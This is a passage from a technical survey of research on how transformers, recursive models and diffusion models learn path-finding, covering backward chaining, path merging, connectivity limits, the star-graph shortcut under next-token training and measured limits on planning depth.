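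Mazes also favour quicker convergence than Sudoku because they can be solved without undoing any step, whereas a hard Sudoku may require trying a digit and taking it back. A solver can find a shortest route by computing every cell's distance from the goal, then moving from the start to cells with ever smaller distances. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a small model that works roughly this way. One layer settles into values that resemble distances. These values determine which neighbour each cell points to, and the model then prunes the resulting tree down to the route. It solved 99.9% of the Maze-Hard test mazes after less than 30 seconds of training, and none without the layer that stores the distances. Its designers built in much of this structure, so the result shows that the task has a simple parallel solution but doesn't show that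 HRM or TRM found it.

A learned shortcut is harder to rule out, because the reported maze tests all use the same generator and grid size, and include only long routes. Dead-end filling alone cannot explain the scores on mazes with loops, and memorised routes would not fit new mazes. On Sudoku, Ren and Liu found that HRM could fail on puzzles with a single empty cell, which are far easier than anything in its training data. Nobody has reported the equivalent maze test, in which the start and goal are only a few steps apart.

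There is also little evidence that the network can detect whether its own route is correct. A probe on HRM's final slow state predicted whether the answer was exactly right with 77.5% accuracy, hardly better than always predicting yes. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026), the halting head of a recursive model learned to recognise correct Sudoku solutions almost perfectly, but never learned to recognise correct Maze-Hard solutions reliably. One reason may be that the choice among equally short routes is arbitrary.

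HRM and TRM search, as defined here, only if they compare alternative routes. A network that computed distances would do this at every loop in the maze, by keeping the shorter way round. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes for each cell's distance to the start and the goal, but marked the scores as unreliable. A better test would be to look for distances during the first segment, then edit them on one side of a loop and see whether the route moves to the other side.

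## Transformers that find paths in trees and graphs within one forward pass

Unlike HRM and TRM, an ordinary transformer cannot run its layers again before it answers. If it has to output the next step of a route immediately, it must do all of its lookahead in one forward pass.

In the usual version of this task, the prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, each as a pair of arbitrarily numbered nodes, and then gives a start and a goal. The model must name the next node on a path to the goal without writing any intermediate steps. If two edges lead away from the start, the model can choose between them reliably only by following the branches or by working back from the goal.

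### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. Each path runs from the root to a leaf, a node with no children, and the model names one node per forward pass. It produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Memorisation can't explain this, because the paper's formula gives about 2 × 10^20 labelled trees of this size.

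The model uses *backward chaining*, starting at the goal and stepping from each node to its parent until it reaches the start. Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the model doesn't have to choose between branches, as it would if it searched down from the root.

Suppose node 4 is the root, with children 9 and 5, and the edges 9→2 and 2→7 lead on to the goal, 7.

- Layer 1 copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position of 7 in the edge 2→7 now holds both numbers. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
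- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies its first node, 2, to the last position.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 9.
- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies 4, the root.

The last position now holds the whole route, and the next node is 9. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that take these upward steps *deduction heads*. The first layer only gathers the edges, so a six-layer model can climb at most five edges.

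Probes support the account of the first layer. Before it, a probe at the position of an edge's second node could hardly identify the edge (an F1 of 0.11), and after it, the probe was perfect. For the climbing, the researchers used a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the head in layer 4 only writes down the node three edges above the goal, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that place. They made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

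(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where each L is a prediction error: with the swaps, for uniform guessing, and for the intact model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence, because the test would have failed if the heads had carried any other information that the model needed.

### When the path is longer than five edges

On longer paths, the same swaps still did little harm in the first four layers, but in the last two they made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two layers must therefore do something else when the goal is too far away.

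These transformers also join partial routes. While the last position climbs from the goal, positions the model no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, climb from other nodes. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*. If the last position has climbed from the goal to node B, and a register token has climbed from B to node A, the model can copy the register token's route and climb several levels in one step.

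The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, and in this model a position can only use what precedes it, so the model picks their starting nodes without information about the goal. It mostly uses fixed defaults. For example, position 36 usually starts from the node numbered 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared.

A probe could read these partial routes from the register tokens with an F1 of 93%. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree had no effect on the model's ability to find paths of up to four edges and very little effect at five. It greatly reduced the model's ability to find longer paths, but did not eliminate it.

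The remainder comes partly from a heuristic in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node it points to and raises the score of the node it leaves. The score of a leaf elsewhere in the tree therefore only falls, while the increases and decreases for a node in the middle of the tree roughly cancel. The heads don't attend to the edge into a child of the current node, so that child's score isn't lowered, and it rises if the child has children.

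This heuristic never rules out a correct step, because a leaf that is not the goal cannot lie on the path. It is much like a single round of dead-end filling. The model has to guess only when more than one child has children of its own. This happens less often on long paths, where the model needs the heuristic, because long paths in a 16-node tree leave few nodes for side branches.

The analysis covers one trained model and only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. Order could matter, because a register token can use only the edges listed before it. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different register tokens.

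Backward chaining produces a plan, but it is not search as defined here, because each step up the tree has only one option. The register tokens hold several partial routes, but the model keeps the one that overlaps the route from the goal, without needing to compare two routes to the goal.

A model can also write out its backward steps instead of using a layer for each. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from goal to root and then reverse it. One attention head finds the next node, while another tracks whether the model is still going up or has started back down. The proof makes the task somewhat easier by supplying each edge as a single input with both nodes already joined. In the model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the first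 layer does this joining.

### Training graphs that block shortcuts

Backward chaining becomes harder if a node can have several parents, because going up then requires choosing between branches too. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this case using directed graphs without cycles. The main model also had six layers, but it had to name only the next node, and an answer counted as correct if it lay on any path to the goal.

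They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must explore to be sure of its choice:

lookahead = min(|P|, max |S_i|),

where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and the |S_i| are the lengths of the other paths that leave the start and share nothing else with it. The formula takes the smaller number because a model can settle the choice either by reaching the goal or by exhausting every wrong branch.

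Random graphs were poor training data because they rarely require a long lookahead. In the *naive* set, each new node receives edges from one to four earlier nodes, which nearly always gives a lookahead of one or two. With 41 nodes, lookaheads above six almost never occur. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a *balanced* set in which every lookahead is equally common. The table lists the steps for building it and the problem each step avoids.

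| Step | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Draw a straight path of the chosen length from start to goal | Short lookaheads dominating the training data |
| Add branches from the start that are as long as this path or one step longer | Ruling out wrong branches because they end early |
| Add a chain of nodes leading into the start | Recognising the start as the only node with no incoming edge |
| Add nodes with up to three parents and three children each, favouring nodes that already have many edges | Relying on every node having just one parent, or only a few edges |
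| Renumber all nodes at random | Guessing a node's place from its number |

The tree model favours children that aren't leaves, but on branches built this way that would help only with a lookahead of one.

Each model trained on 883 million examples. The model trained on naive graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, even those that occasionally occurred in its training data, such as five. The model trained on star graphs, which have several straight arms leading away from the start, did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types. When its training examples had lookaheads of at most 12, it could still handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, although the prompt had room for lookaheads of up to 20.

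### How path merging doubles the reach of each layer

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the successful models use *path merging*. Each node's embedding (its list of activations) stores the set of nodes reachable from that node within some number of steps. At each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its own set and adds that node's set to its own. All nodes do this at once, so the number of steps covered can double at every layer.

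Take a chain of eight edges, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge, and merging begins in the second.

| After layer | Stored at node 1 | Stored at node 3 | Stored at node 5 | Edges covered from node 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 | 8 |

By layer 3, node 1's set already includes node 3, so node 1 adds node 3's set, which ends at 5, to its own. In layer 4, it adds node 5's set, which now ends at 9. Climbing one edge per layer, as in the tree model, would take nine layers to cover the same chain. If the start has several children, the right one is the child whose set contains the goal. The sets can also record which nodes lead to each node instead of which nodes it can reach.

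The researchers looked for this algorithm by analysing 2,000 new problems one at a time. They set each attention weight in turn to zero or to a large value, and kept the weights for which this clearly lowered the score of the model's answer or disturbed a later attention weight that mattered. They then replaced node numbers and removed position information in the prompt to see what each of these attention steps depended on. They counted a problem as explained if merging steps formed an unbroken route to the final answer from every node on the path.

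By this standard, path merging explained nearly all problems for the successful models, but not for a model with random weights. The method detects path merging well but is less able to rule out other mechanisms, because it discards attention steps that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes connected to the start or the goal. Saparov and colleagues accept that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside path merging. A more direct test would be to write a false entry into one node's stored set and see whether the model's answer changed to match.

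The models also merge less efficiently than the table suggests, because they often copy a smaller set than the largest one available. Six layers could cover 32 edges with perfect doubling, so training on lookaheads of up to 20 did not require that efficiency. The model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 probably failed just beyond that range because it had learned only enough merging for its training problems, and its spare layers did not automatically extend its reach.

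Path merging is closer to search than backward chaining because it examines every branch leaving the start and selects one that contains the goal. The set of nodes reachable through a branch shows whether it leads to the goal but not the order of the steps, so the model can choose a good first move without having a complete plan.

### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer models on graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random starts for each size. As the graphs got larger, fewer models learned the task within 236 million examples, and at the largest sizes almost none did. By the count above, eight layers of path merging could cover 128 edges, so the models that failed on graphs of a few dozen nodes had enough depth to run the algorithm but didn't learn it.

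Making the models larger did not help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models learned part of the task and reached a plateau sooner, but the time they then took to learn the full solution showed no relation to their size. A design closer to current language models, with a different way of encoding positions, gave the same result. All these models are tiny compared with language models, and Saparov and colleagues say much larger ones might behave differently. They also suggest that training on easy graphs first might help.

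In one version of the task, the model writes out its search one step at a time. It receives the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search has visited so far, and predicts the next node to visit. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, because the model no longer has to look far ahead. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so the total computation did not fall.

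The other version, *selection-inference*, splits each step into two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names the child. As before, four-layer models had trouble with larger graphs, and making the models larger did not make the task easier to learn.

### Training examples beyond a network's reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of when a transformer learns an algorithm for graphs and when it learns a heuristic. Its task is simpler in some ways. The edges have no direction, the input is a table A with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and the network must determine for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them.

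The table also has a 1 for each node paired with itself. In the kth power of A, the entry for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart. A network can therefore solve the task by computing a high enough power of A.

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its result h to what came before, instead of adding the two together. Leaving out a scaling factor, layer ℓ computes

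h_0 = [I, A]

h_ℓ = [h_{ℓ−1}, ReLU(h_{ℓ−1} W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}ᵀ) h_{ℓ−1}],

where I is the identity matrix, W_ℓ holds the layer's weights, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If W_ℓ is the identity matrix, the first layer multiplies h_0 by its own transpose, which gives I + A², and then by h_0 again, which gives I + A² and A + A³. The highest power has gone from 1 to 3. The next layer raises it to 9, and after L layers it is 3^L.

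The highest power triples because each layer uses the stored information three times. On the chain of nine nodes, now with undirected edges, node 1 begins with the set 1–2 and node 3 with 2–4. The sets overlap at node 2, so node 1 attends to node 3, adds its set, and reaches node 4, three steps away. In the next layer, node 1 has the set 1–4 and node 7 has 4–9. These overlap at node 4, so node 1 attends to node 7 and reaches node 9, the end of the chain.

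In path merging, a node attends to a node already in its own set, so its reach only doubles. Here it attends to any node whose set overlaps its own, so its reach can triple. If each set extends r steps, the other node can be 2r steps away, and its set extends another r steps beyond that. The overlap rule is valid because you can cross undirected edges either way. In a directed graph, two nodes whose sets of reachable nodes overlap might share only a descendant, with no path between them. In a directed version, each node would also need to store the nodes that lead to it.

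Ye and colleagues also proved that 3^L is a strict limit for this type of network when it has L layers and no negative weights. Whatever those weights are, the network fails on some graph with a *diameter* (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) of 3^L + 1. Trained networks had the same limit even though their weights could become negative. Those with two layers were reliable up to 9 steps, and those with three layers up to 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also limited to 9 steps.

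### The node-degree heuristic

A network may fail to learn an algorithm that it is able to run. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, but they failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though connected nodes in such a graph are at most nine steps apart. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes in which every node connects to all the others in its group. Adding more layers did not help.

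The explanation starts from the fact that renumbering the nodes should not change the answer. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer of the simplified network respects this symmetry, and no weight is negative, each layer's weights must have the form

W_ℓ = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J,

where J is a matrix filled with ones, P and Q are small matrices of learned numbers, and ⊗ replaces each entry of P or Q with that multiple of I or J. The part with I passes information only between nodes that the graph connects, and computes the powers of A. The part with J ignores the links between nodes and adds up whole rows of numbers. Applied to A, it gives each node's *degree*, the number of edges it has.

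In random graphs, two nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected piece, so a network that relies on degree, the number of edges a node has, will predict that they are connected. In the graph with two separate groups, every node has a high degree, so the network will wrongly predict that nodes in different groups are connected.

The training data determine which part dominates. Suppose a graph contains two connected nodes twelve steps apart. A two-layer network can't trace a path that long, so it can reduce its error on this pair only by strengthening the degree heuristic. Disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic, because it predicts connections in them that don't exist, which increases the error. At first both parts grow, since both help with easy pairs. Later, the heuristic shrinks if most training graphs are within the network's limit, and grows if too many are beyond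 it.

The remedy is to remove graphs with a diameter above 3^L from the training data. In a simplified one-layer network, this left almost nothing except the part that computes powers of A. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained this way solved the graphs with two chains and did better on the graphs with two dense groups. Including a small share of graphs above the limit in the training data did no noticeable harm.

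Making the training graphs too easy also caused failures. A one-layer network can handle distances of at most three steps. When the training graphs had a maximum diameter of two, it learned to handle distances of up to two but not three. When the maximum was four, it did poorly even on short chains. A maximum of three worked best.

A similar pattern appears in the other experiments. Saparov and colleagues' naive graphs were too easy, and models trained on them never learned to look far ahead. Many of Brinkmann and colleagues' trees were too deep for simple backward chaining, and their model learned a heuristic for those. The heuristic supplemented backward chaining instead of replacing it, perhaps because the model could detect how far its chain had got.

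The limit does not explain why models failed to learn from larger balanced graphs, which were well within what eight layers can handle. Training only on graphs the network can handle seems to be necessary for learning a reliable algorithm, but it isn't enough. The proofs about training also assume a simplified network with weights in the symmetric form from the start, although networks trained without that restriction moved close to that form.

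### Learning one graph from yes-or-no examples

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, instead trained each four-layer transformer on a single directed graph, without ever giving it the full graph. Each example consists of two nodes and a label for whether a path leads from one to the other, and the test uses pairs left out of training.

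The models did very well on grids, where every edge runs in the positive direction along one of the axes. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, test accuracy approached 100%, and larger models did better. However, a model that learns each node's coordinates can solve the task without path-finding, because a path from u to v exists exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of u. High accuracy on grids is therefore not evidence of search.

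Graphs made of many separate chains were harder. With ten chains of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 80%, and larger models did no better, but with ten chains of 20 nodes or more, accuracy came close to 100%. Grids with more dimensions were also harder, and adding nodes to them again helped more than enlarging the model.

Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are difficult because they have no simple low-dimensional coordinates, but two dimensions are enough under their definition. For example, the chain A→B→C can have coordinates (0, 10), (1, 11) and (2, 12), and the chain D→E→F can have (10, 0), (11, 1) and (12, 2). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but going from a node in one chain to a node in the other raises one coordinate and lowers the other, which correctly indicates that there is no path. The same arrangement works for any number of chains.

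So the number of dimensions can't explain the difference between the chains and the two-dimensional grids. The amount of training data is a more likely explanation, which Roy and Saparov also suggest. A chain of ten nodes has only 45 connected pairs from which a model can learn the chain's order, while a chain of 40 has 780.

### What a second layer and further depth can add

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how much depth a transformer needs to write out a depth-first search of a directed graph. Given an edge list, a single layer can find the token that matches the current node, but the child's name is on the next token, so the layer has to bring information about nearly all the edges to the output position at once. On dense graphs with N nodes, the product of its heads, width and numerical precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to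 N². With two layers, a product on the order of N log N is enough. The comparison concerns how much information each layer can deliver, and does not imply that the two-layer model has fewer parameters or runs faster.

In their two-layer design, the first layer copies each token to its neighbour, as in the tree model. The second layer has two heads. One raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers the scores of nodes already visited, so that only unvisited children stand out. The other finds the node from which the search first reached the current node. Each completed visit to a child appears in the written trace as a departure and a return, which cancel out and leave only that earlier node. It gets a lower score than an unvisited child, so the model goes back only when the current node has no unvisited children.

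Extra layers let the model look ahead before each written step. With k layers, for any k of at least three, the design can prefer a child that lies on a path to the goal of at most

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps from the current node. The stored sets double at each extra layer, as in path merging, because nodes look each other up by name and not by overlap. Six layers give a horizon of nine steps, fewer than the 32 edges of ideal path merging, because this design uses two layers to prepare its records and one to choose the move. The formula describes what one particular design can do, so other designs might look further. Ma and Sojoudi also note that looking ahead does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

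Their proof that training can produce this behaviour covers only the two-layer model. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts only where the second layer's heads attend. All the training examples use one small graph with its nodes renumbered at random, in which the search visits each child of a node and returns. Under idealised training with infinitely small steps, the error falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. The score for moving forward grows like 2 log t, where t is training time, and the score for going back grows like log t, so the preference for unvisited children keeps growing.

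In an experiment with 16-node graphs, the model eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test positions. The hardest positions were those where the current node had an edge back to its parent, because both heads then raised the parent's score. The model took about 500 times as long to get these right as it did for the others.

Saparov and colleagues trained every layer from random weights and found that depth-first search became harder to learn as graphs grew. The proof is consistent with this result because it assumes a model whose first layer already reads the edges correctly and whose starting weights favour the right attention pattern.

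## Path-finding tasks on which next-token training learns a shortcut

The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained learned to look several steps ahead, but they only had to name the next node. When a model learns to write out a whole route, *next-token training* teaches it to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, so it is given the first part of the right route whenever it predicts a later part. On one very simple kind of graph, models trained this way learned to continue a route that had already been started, but not how to choose one.

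### The star graph

A star graph has a centre and several arms of equal length. The prompt gives the shuffled edges, with the centre as the start and the last node of one arm as the goal. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal.

```
S → A → B → C
S → D → E → F
S → H → I → J
```

If the goal is F, the answer is S, D, E, F. Three edges leave S, and nothing near S shows which one leads to F, so the model must look ahead to choose D. After D, only one edge leads onward from each node. Working back from the goal involves no choice, as in the trees of Brinkmann and colleagues.

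Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained a small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model, from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models generally fitted their training data perfectly but solved only about one new graph in d, where d is the number of arms. A model that picked an arm at random and followed it to the end would do about as well.

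### How the first step loses its training signal

Let p be the prompt and r_1, r_2, … the nodes after the centre. Next-token training maximises

Σ log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_{i−1}).

When the model has to predict E, its input already contains D. A transformer quickly learns to find the edge that starts with D and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. The rule is right for every node after the first, so more training data would not steer the model away from it.

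Once the model has learned the rule, it can learn only from its errors on the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these errors give it too little to learn from. If tracing back from the goal takes n steps, and the network could perform any of c operations at each step, there are c^n possible combinations, or 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. If one wrong operation makes the final answer arbitrary, getting the other three right does not reduce the error, so training gets no signal from partial success. They acknowledge that there would be far fewer combinations to search if the network were inclined to repeat the same operation.

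To check for the cheat, they gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first node. The models almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it was the wrong one, except on stars with 20 arms. This confirms that the models follow edges, but a model that could also choose the correct first node would probably do the same, since no path leads from the wrong arm to the goal.

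Changing the training task is more informative. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, with the centre counted as part of each path.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
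| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Reversing the path makes the task easy because the model starts at the goal and looks up one predecessor at a time, so it no longer needs lookahead.

*Teacherless* training keeps the original order but replaces the earlier answer nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model has to work out every node from the prompt alone, which rules out the cheat. GPT-2 Large learned to solve the task this way on several kinds of star graph, and in the run that Bachmann and Nagarajan plotted, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. This is lookahead, since the model has to work out the route before it can give the first node. But the method is unreliable, as the small transformer succeeded only with two arms and five nodes per path, and Mamba never succeeded.

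Training on the first node alone also removes the cheat, yet accuracy stays at chance. So the cheat makes the first node harder to learn because it removes the training signal from the later nodes, not because it interferes with learning the first node. Teacherless training preserves that signal.

### Is next-token training to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) examines why the first node is so hard to learn when the prompt names the goal. The experiments trained small transformers on two million graphs whose paths had five nodes, with 11 runs in nearly every setting. A run counted as a success if the model got at least 95% of paths right.

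In a *decoder-only* transformer, the design used by most language models, each position can use only the tokens before it. In an *encoder-only* transformer, every position can use the tokens at all the others. An *encoder-decoder* lets every position in the prompt use the whole prompt, then writes the answer from left to right. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Model and training | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
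| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder-only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decoder-only, arms kept together in the edge list | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, with the start and goal named before the edges | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decoder-only, two goals per graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoder-decoder, two goals per graph | 9% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoder-only, two goals per graph | 100% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
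| Larger encoder-only, two goals per graph | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Keeping the edges of each arm together helps a lot, but it also lets the network take a shortcut by finding the edge that contains the goal and jumping back a fixed number of positions to the start of the same arm. Frydenlund wrote a program that does this with the same number of layers however long the arms are. These successes therefore show that shuffling the edges is part of the difficulty, but not that the model can follow edges back from the goal.

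Shuffling the edges creates another problem for a decoder-only transformer, because an edge may appear before the edges it connects to. Frydenlund proved that such a transformer can still solve the task, but the solution needs different rules depending on which edge comes first. Putting the start and goal before a shuffled edge list did not help.

Overfitting was another problem. There are so many possible graphs that the training data almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so a network can fit the data using accidental associations between nodes and answers. For the "two goals per graph" rows, the training data include a second copy of each graph with a different goal. With three or more arms, this stopped most decoder-only runs from overfitting, but they still didn't learn the task.

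Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from combining next-token training with a decoder-only model. The few successful encoder-decoder runs support this, because they succeeded even though the model also saw the correct earlier nodes during training. The encoder-only results are weaker evidence about the shortcut, because that training hides random parts of the answer, often including the node from which the model would have followed an edge.

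### Predicting several tokens at once

In *multi-token prediction*, a model learns to predict several future tokens from the same position, usually with a separate output stage, or *head*, for each. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method only in training. In testing, the model wrote one token at a time with its first head, like an ordinary language model.

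On star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. A model that also predicted one token further ahead reached 100% with 500,000 examples. It still wrote the path from start to goal, so the extra prediction must have taught it to look ahead and identify the right arm before writing any of the answer.

Multi-token prediction also helps on tasks without this shortcut. Huang and colleagues used small binary trees in which every step along the path requires a choice, so copying the next edge isn't enough. Next-token models improved on these trees with more data and more parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens.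 On Countdown, where the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

To explain the improvement, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star with two arms and three nodes per path: a start S, a middle node V and a goal G. The prompt ends with G followed by S, and the model must next produce V. It can find V by backward chaining, much like the first two layers of the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues. Layer 1 copies the previous token to each position, which puts G at the final position and V at the position of G in the edge V→G. Layer 2 then matches the G copied to the final position with the G in the edge, and copies V.

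The second head makes this easier to learn. In the simplified model, that head reads layer 1 directly and has to predict G, the token just before the final position. Training the head therefore trains layer 1 to copy the previous token, and layer 2 then only has to learn to match nodes.

With next-token training, layer 1 gets its training signal only through layer 2, which at first attends equally to all positions. Huang and colleagues proved that this pushes layer 1 away from copying the previous token. The answer V is never just before the final position, so the model initially gains more from attending to the rest of the edge list, where V appears.

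The proof covers a very easy case, paths of three nodes, where the first step is the node before the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary next-token training to learn this easily. The proof also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, and it relies on the second head's answer being the goal, which the prompt already contains. On a five-node path, the second head has to predict a node that the model must work out. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on five-armed stars with five nodes per path, which suggests that transformers can also learn the backward strategy on longer paths, even if the proof doesn't cover them.

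### Diffusion models start from the easy end

A discrete diffusion model starts with every position in the answer masked and fills them in over several passes, usually the ones it is most confident about first, so it doesn't have to write from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion and next-token models with nearly the same transformer design. As the star graphs grew, the next-token models needed rapidly increasing amounts of training data, while the diffusion models needed only slightly more.

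The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. Each pass only had to find the predecessor of a node that was already in place, so the hard first choice became a series of simple look-ups. Trainin and colleagues tested this explanation with three versions of the task:

- When the answer was the reversed path, next-token models could use the same look-ups, and they needed about as much data as diffusion models.
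- When the answer was only the first node after the centre, diffusion models couldn't write down the later nodes first, and they lost their advantage.
- When the prompt included the first node, neither kind of model had to choose an arm, and the amounts of data were again similar.

The model's accuracy fell when it was forced to fill in more positions per pass, which also suggests that it needs to work step by step. On two-armed stars with 20 nodes per path, average accuracy per node was 99.96% with one position per pass, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. With eight, the model got only about 4% of the nodes in the middle of the path right.

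Trainin and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learned a shortcut rather than lookahead. The shortcut is still a correct method for every star graph, since each node on an arm has just one predecessor. The model chains backward over several passes and writes the intermediate nodes into the answer, which avoids working out the whole chain before committing to a node.

The model can also adapt its order to the graph. In another test, both the start and the goal were next to junctions, but the prompt named a node in the middle of the path. The model began at that node and worked outward in both directions. Every step from that node was forced, so the tests do not show what the model would do on a graph with no such node.

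### Next-token training can still produce lookahead

Trainin and colleagues also found that ordinary decoder-only transformers could learn the star task, including stars with shuffled edges and four nodes beyond the centre. The models reached over 95% accuracy in most settings when trained on up to 50 million unique graphs to predict the tokens of the edge list as well as the path. Models trained to predict only the path failed to converge with the same number of graphs.

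Most edges in a random list are unpredictable, so it isn't obvious why predicting them helps. Trainin and colleagues suggest that it makes the model represent the graph's structure. The activations of their next-token model grouped nodes by distance from the centre much more clearly than those of the diffusion model. This evidence is only correlational, but the model's success does require lookahead, because it had to choose the first node before writing the others.

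The next-token model's accuracy rose in two jumps. The first came at the same point in training as the diffusion model's single jump, probably when both had learned to follow single edges. The next-token model then made little progress for a long time before it learned to choose the correct arm. The cheat may therefore be a first stage in learning lookahead, and models trained on less data, or only on the path, may never get past it.

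### How many steps models discover

Choosing the right arm becomes harder as the arms get longer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long the arms could be before models failed to learn the task without any written steps. Each model saw arms of a single length in training, so it could not learn a short version of the method and then extend it. It also received no training signal for the intermediate steps, because it had to name only the first node after the centre.

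An arm with m nodes beyond the centre counts as m planning steps, although tracing back from the goal to the first node takes only m − 1 look-ups. A model passes at a given length if it does significantly better than chance for at least one number of arms between two and ten, so a pass doesn't require high accuracy.

| Model | How it learned the task | Most planning steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
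| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The researchers switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning. Without examples, the model managed only five steps. They could not fine-tune it, so the seven-step result may underestimate what it could learn.

Larger models did much better on stars with many arms than on stars with long arms. The small transformer failed on stars with ten arms of three nodes and Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly, but neither model could learn stars with arms of four nodes. This agrees with the original failure on stars with five nodes per path, because each path includes the centre and so has an arm of four nodes.

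It may also explain why predicting one extra token was enough for Huang and colleagues. On a five-node path, the second node after the centre is two look-ups from the goal, which is the most the small transformer could learn. A model trained to predict that node needs only one more look-up to find the first node.

Models could apply a method to problems with more steps than the ones they could learn it from. Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance, but models trained on shorter arms did better than chance on arms of up to eight nodes. When these models failed on longer arms, they often named a node on the right arm but too close to the goal. Such errors made up 95% of the total in Qwen 2.5-7B, as expected if the network traces the route back from the goal and stops too early.

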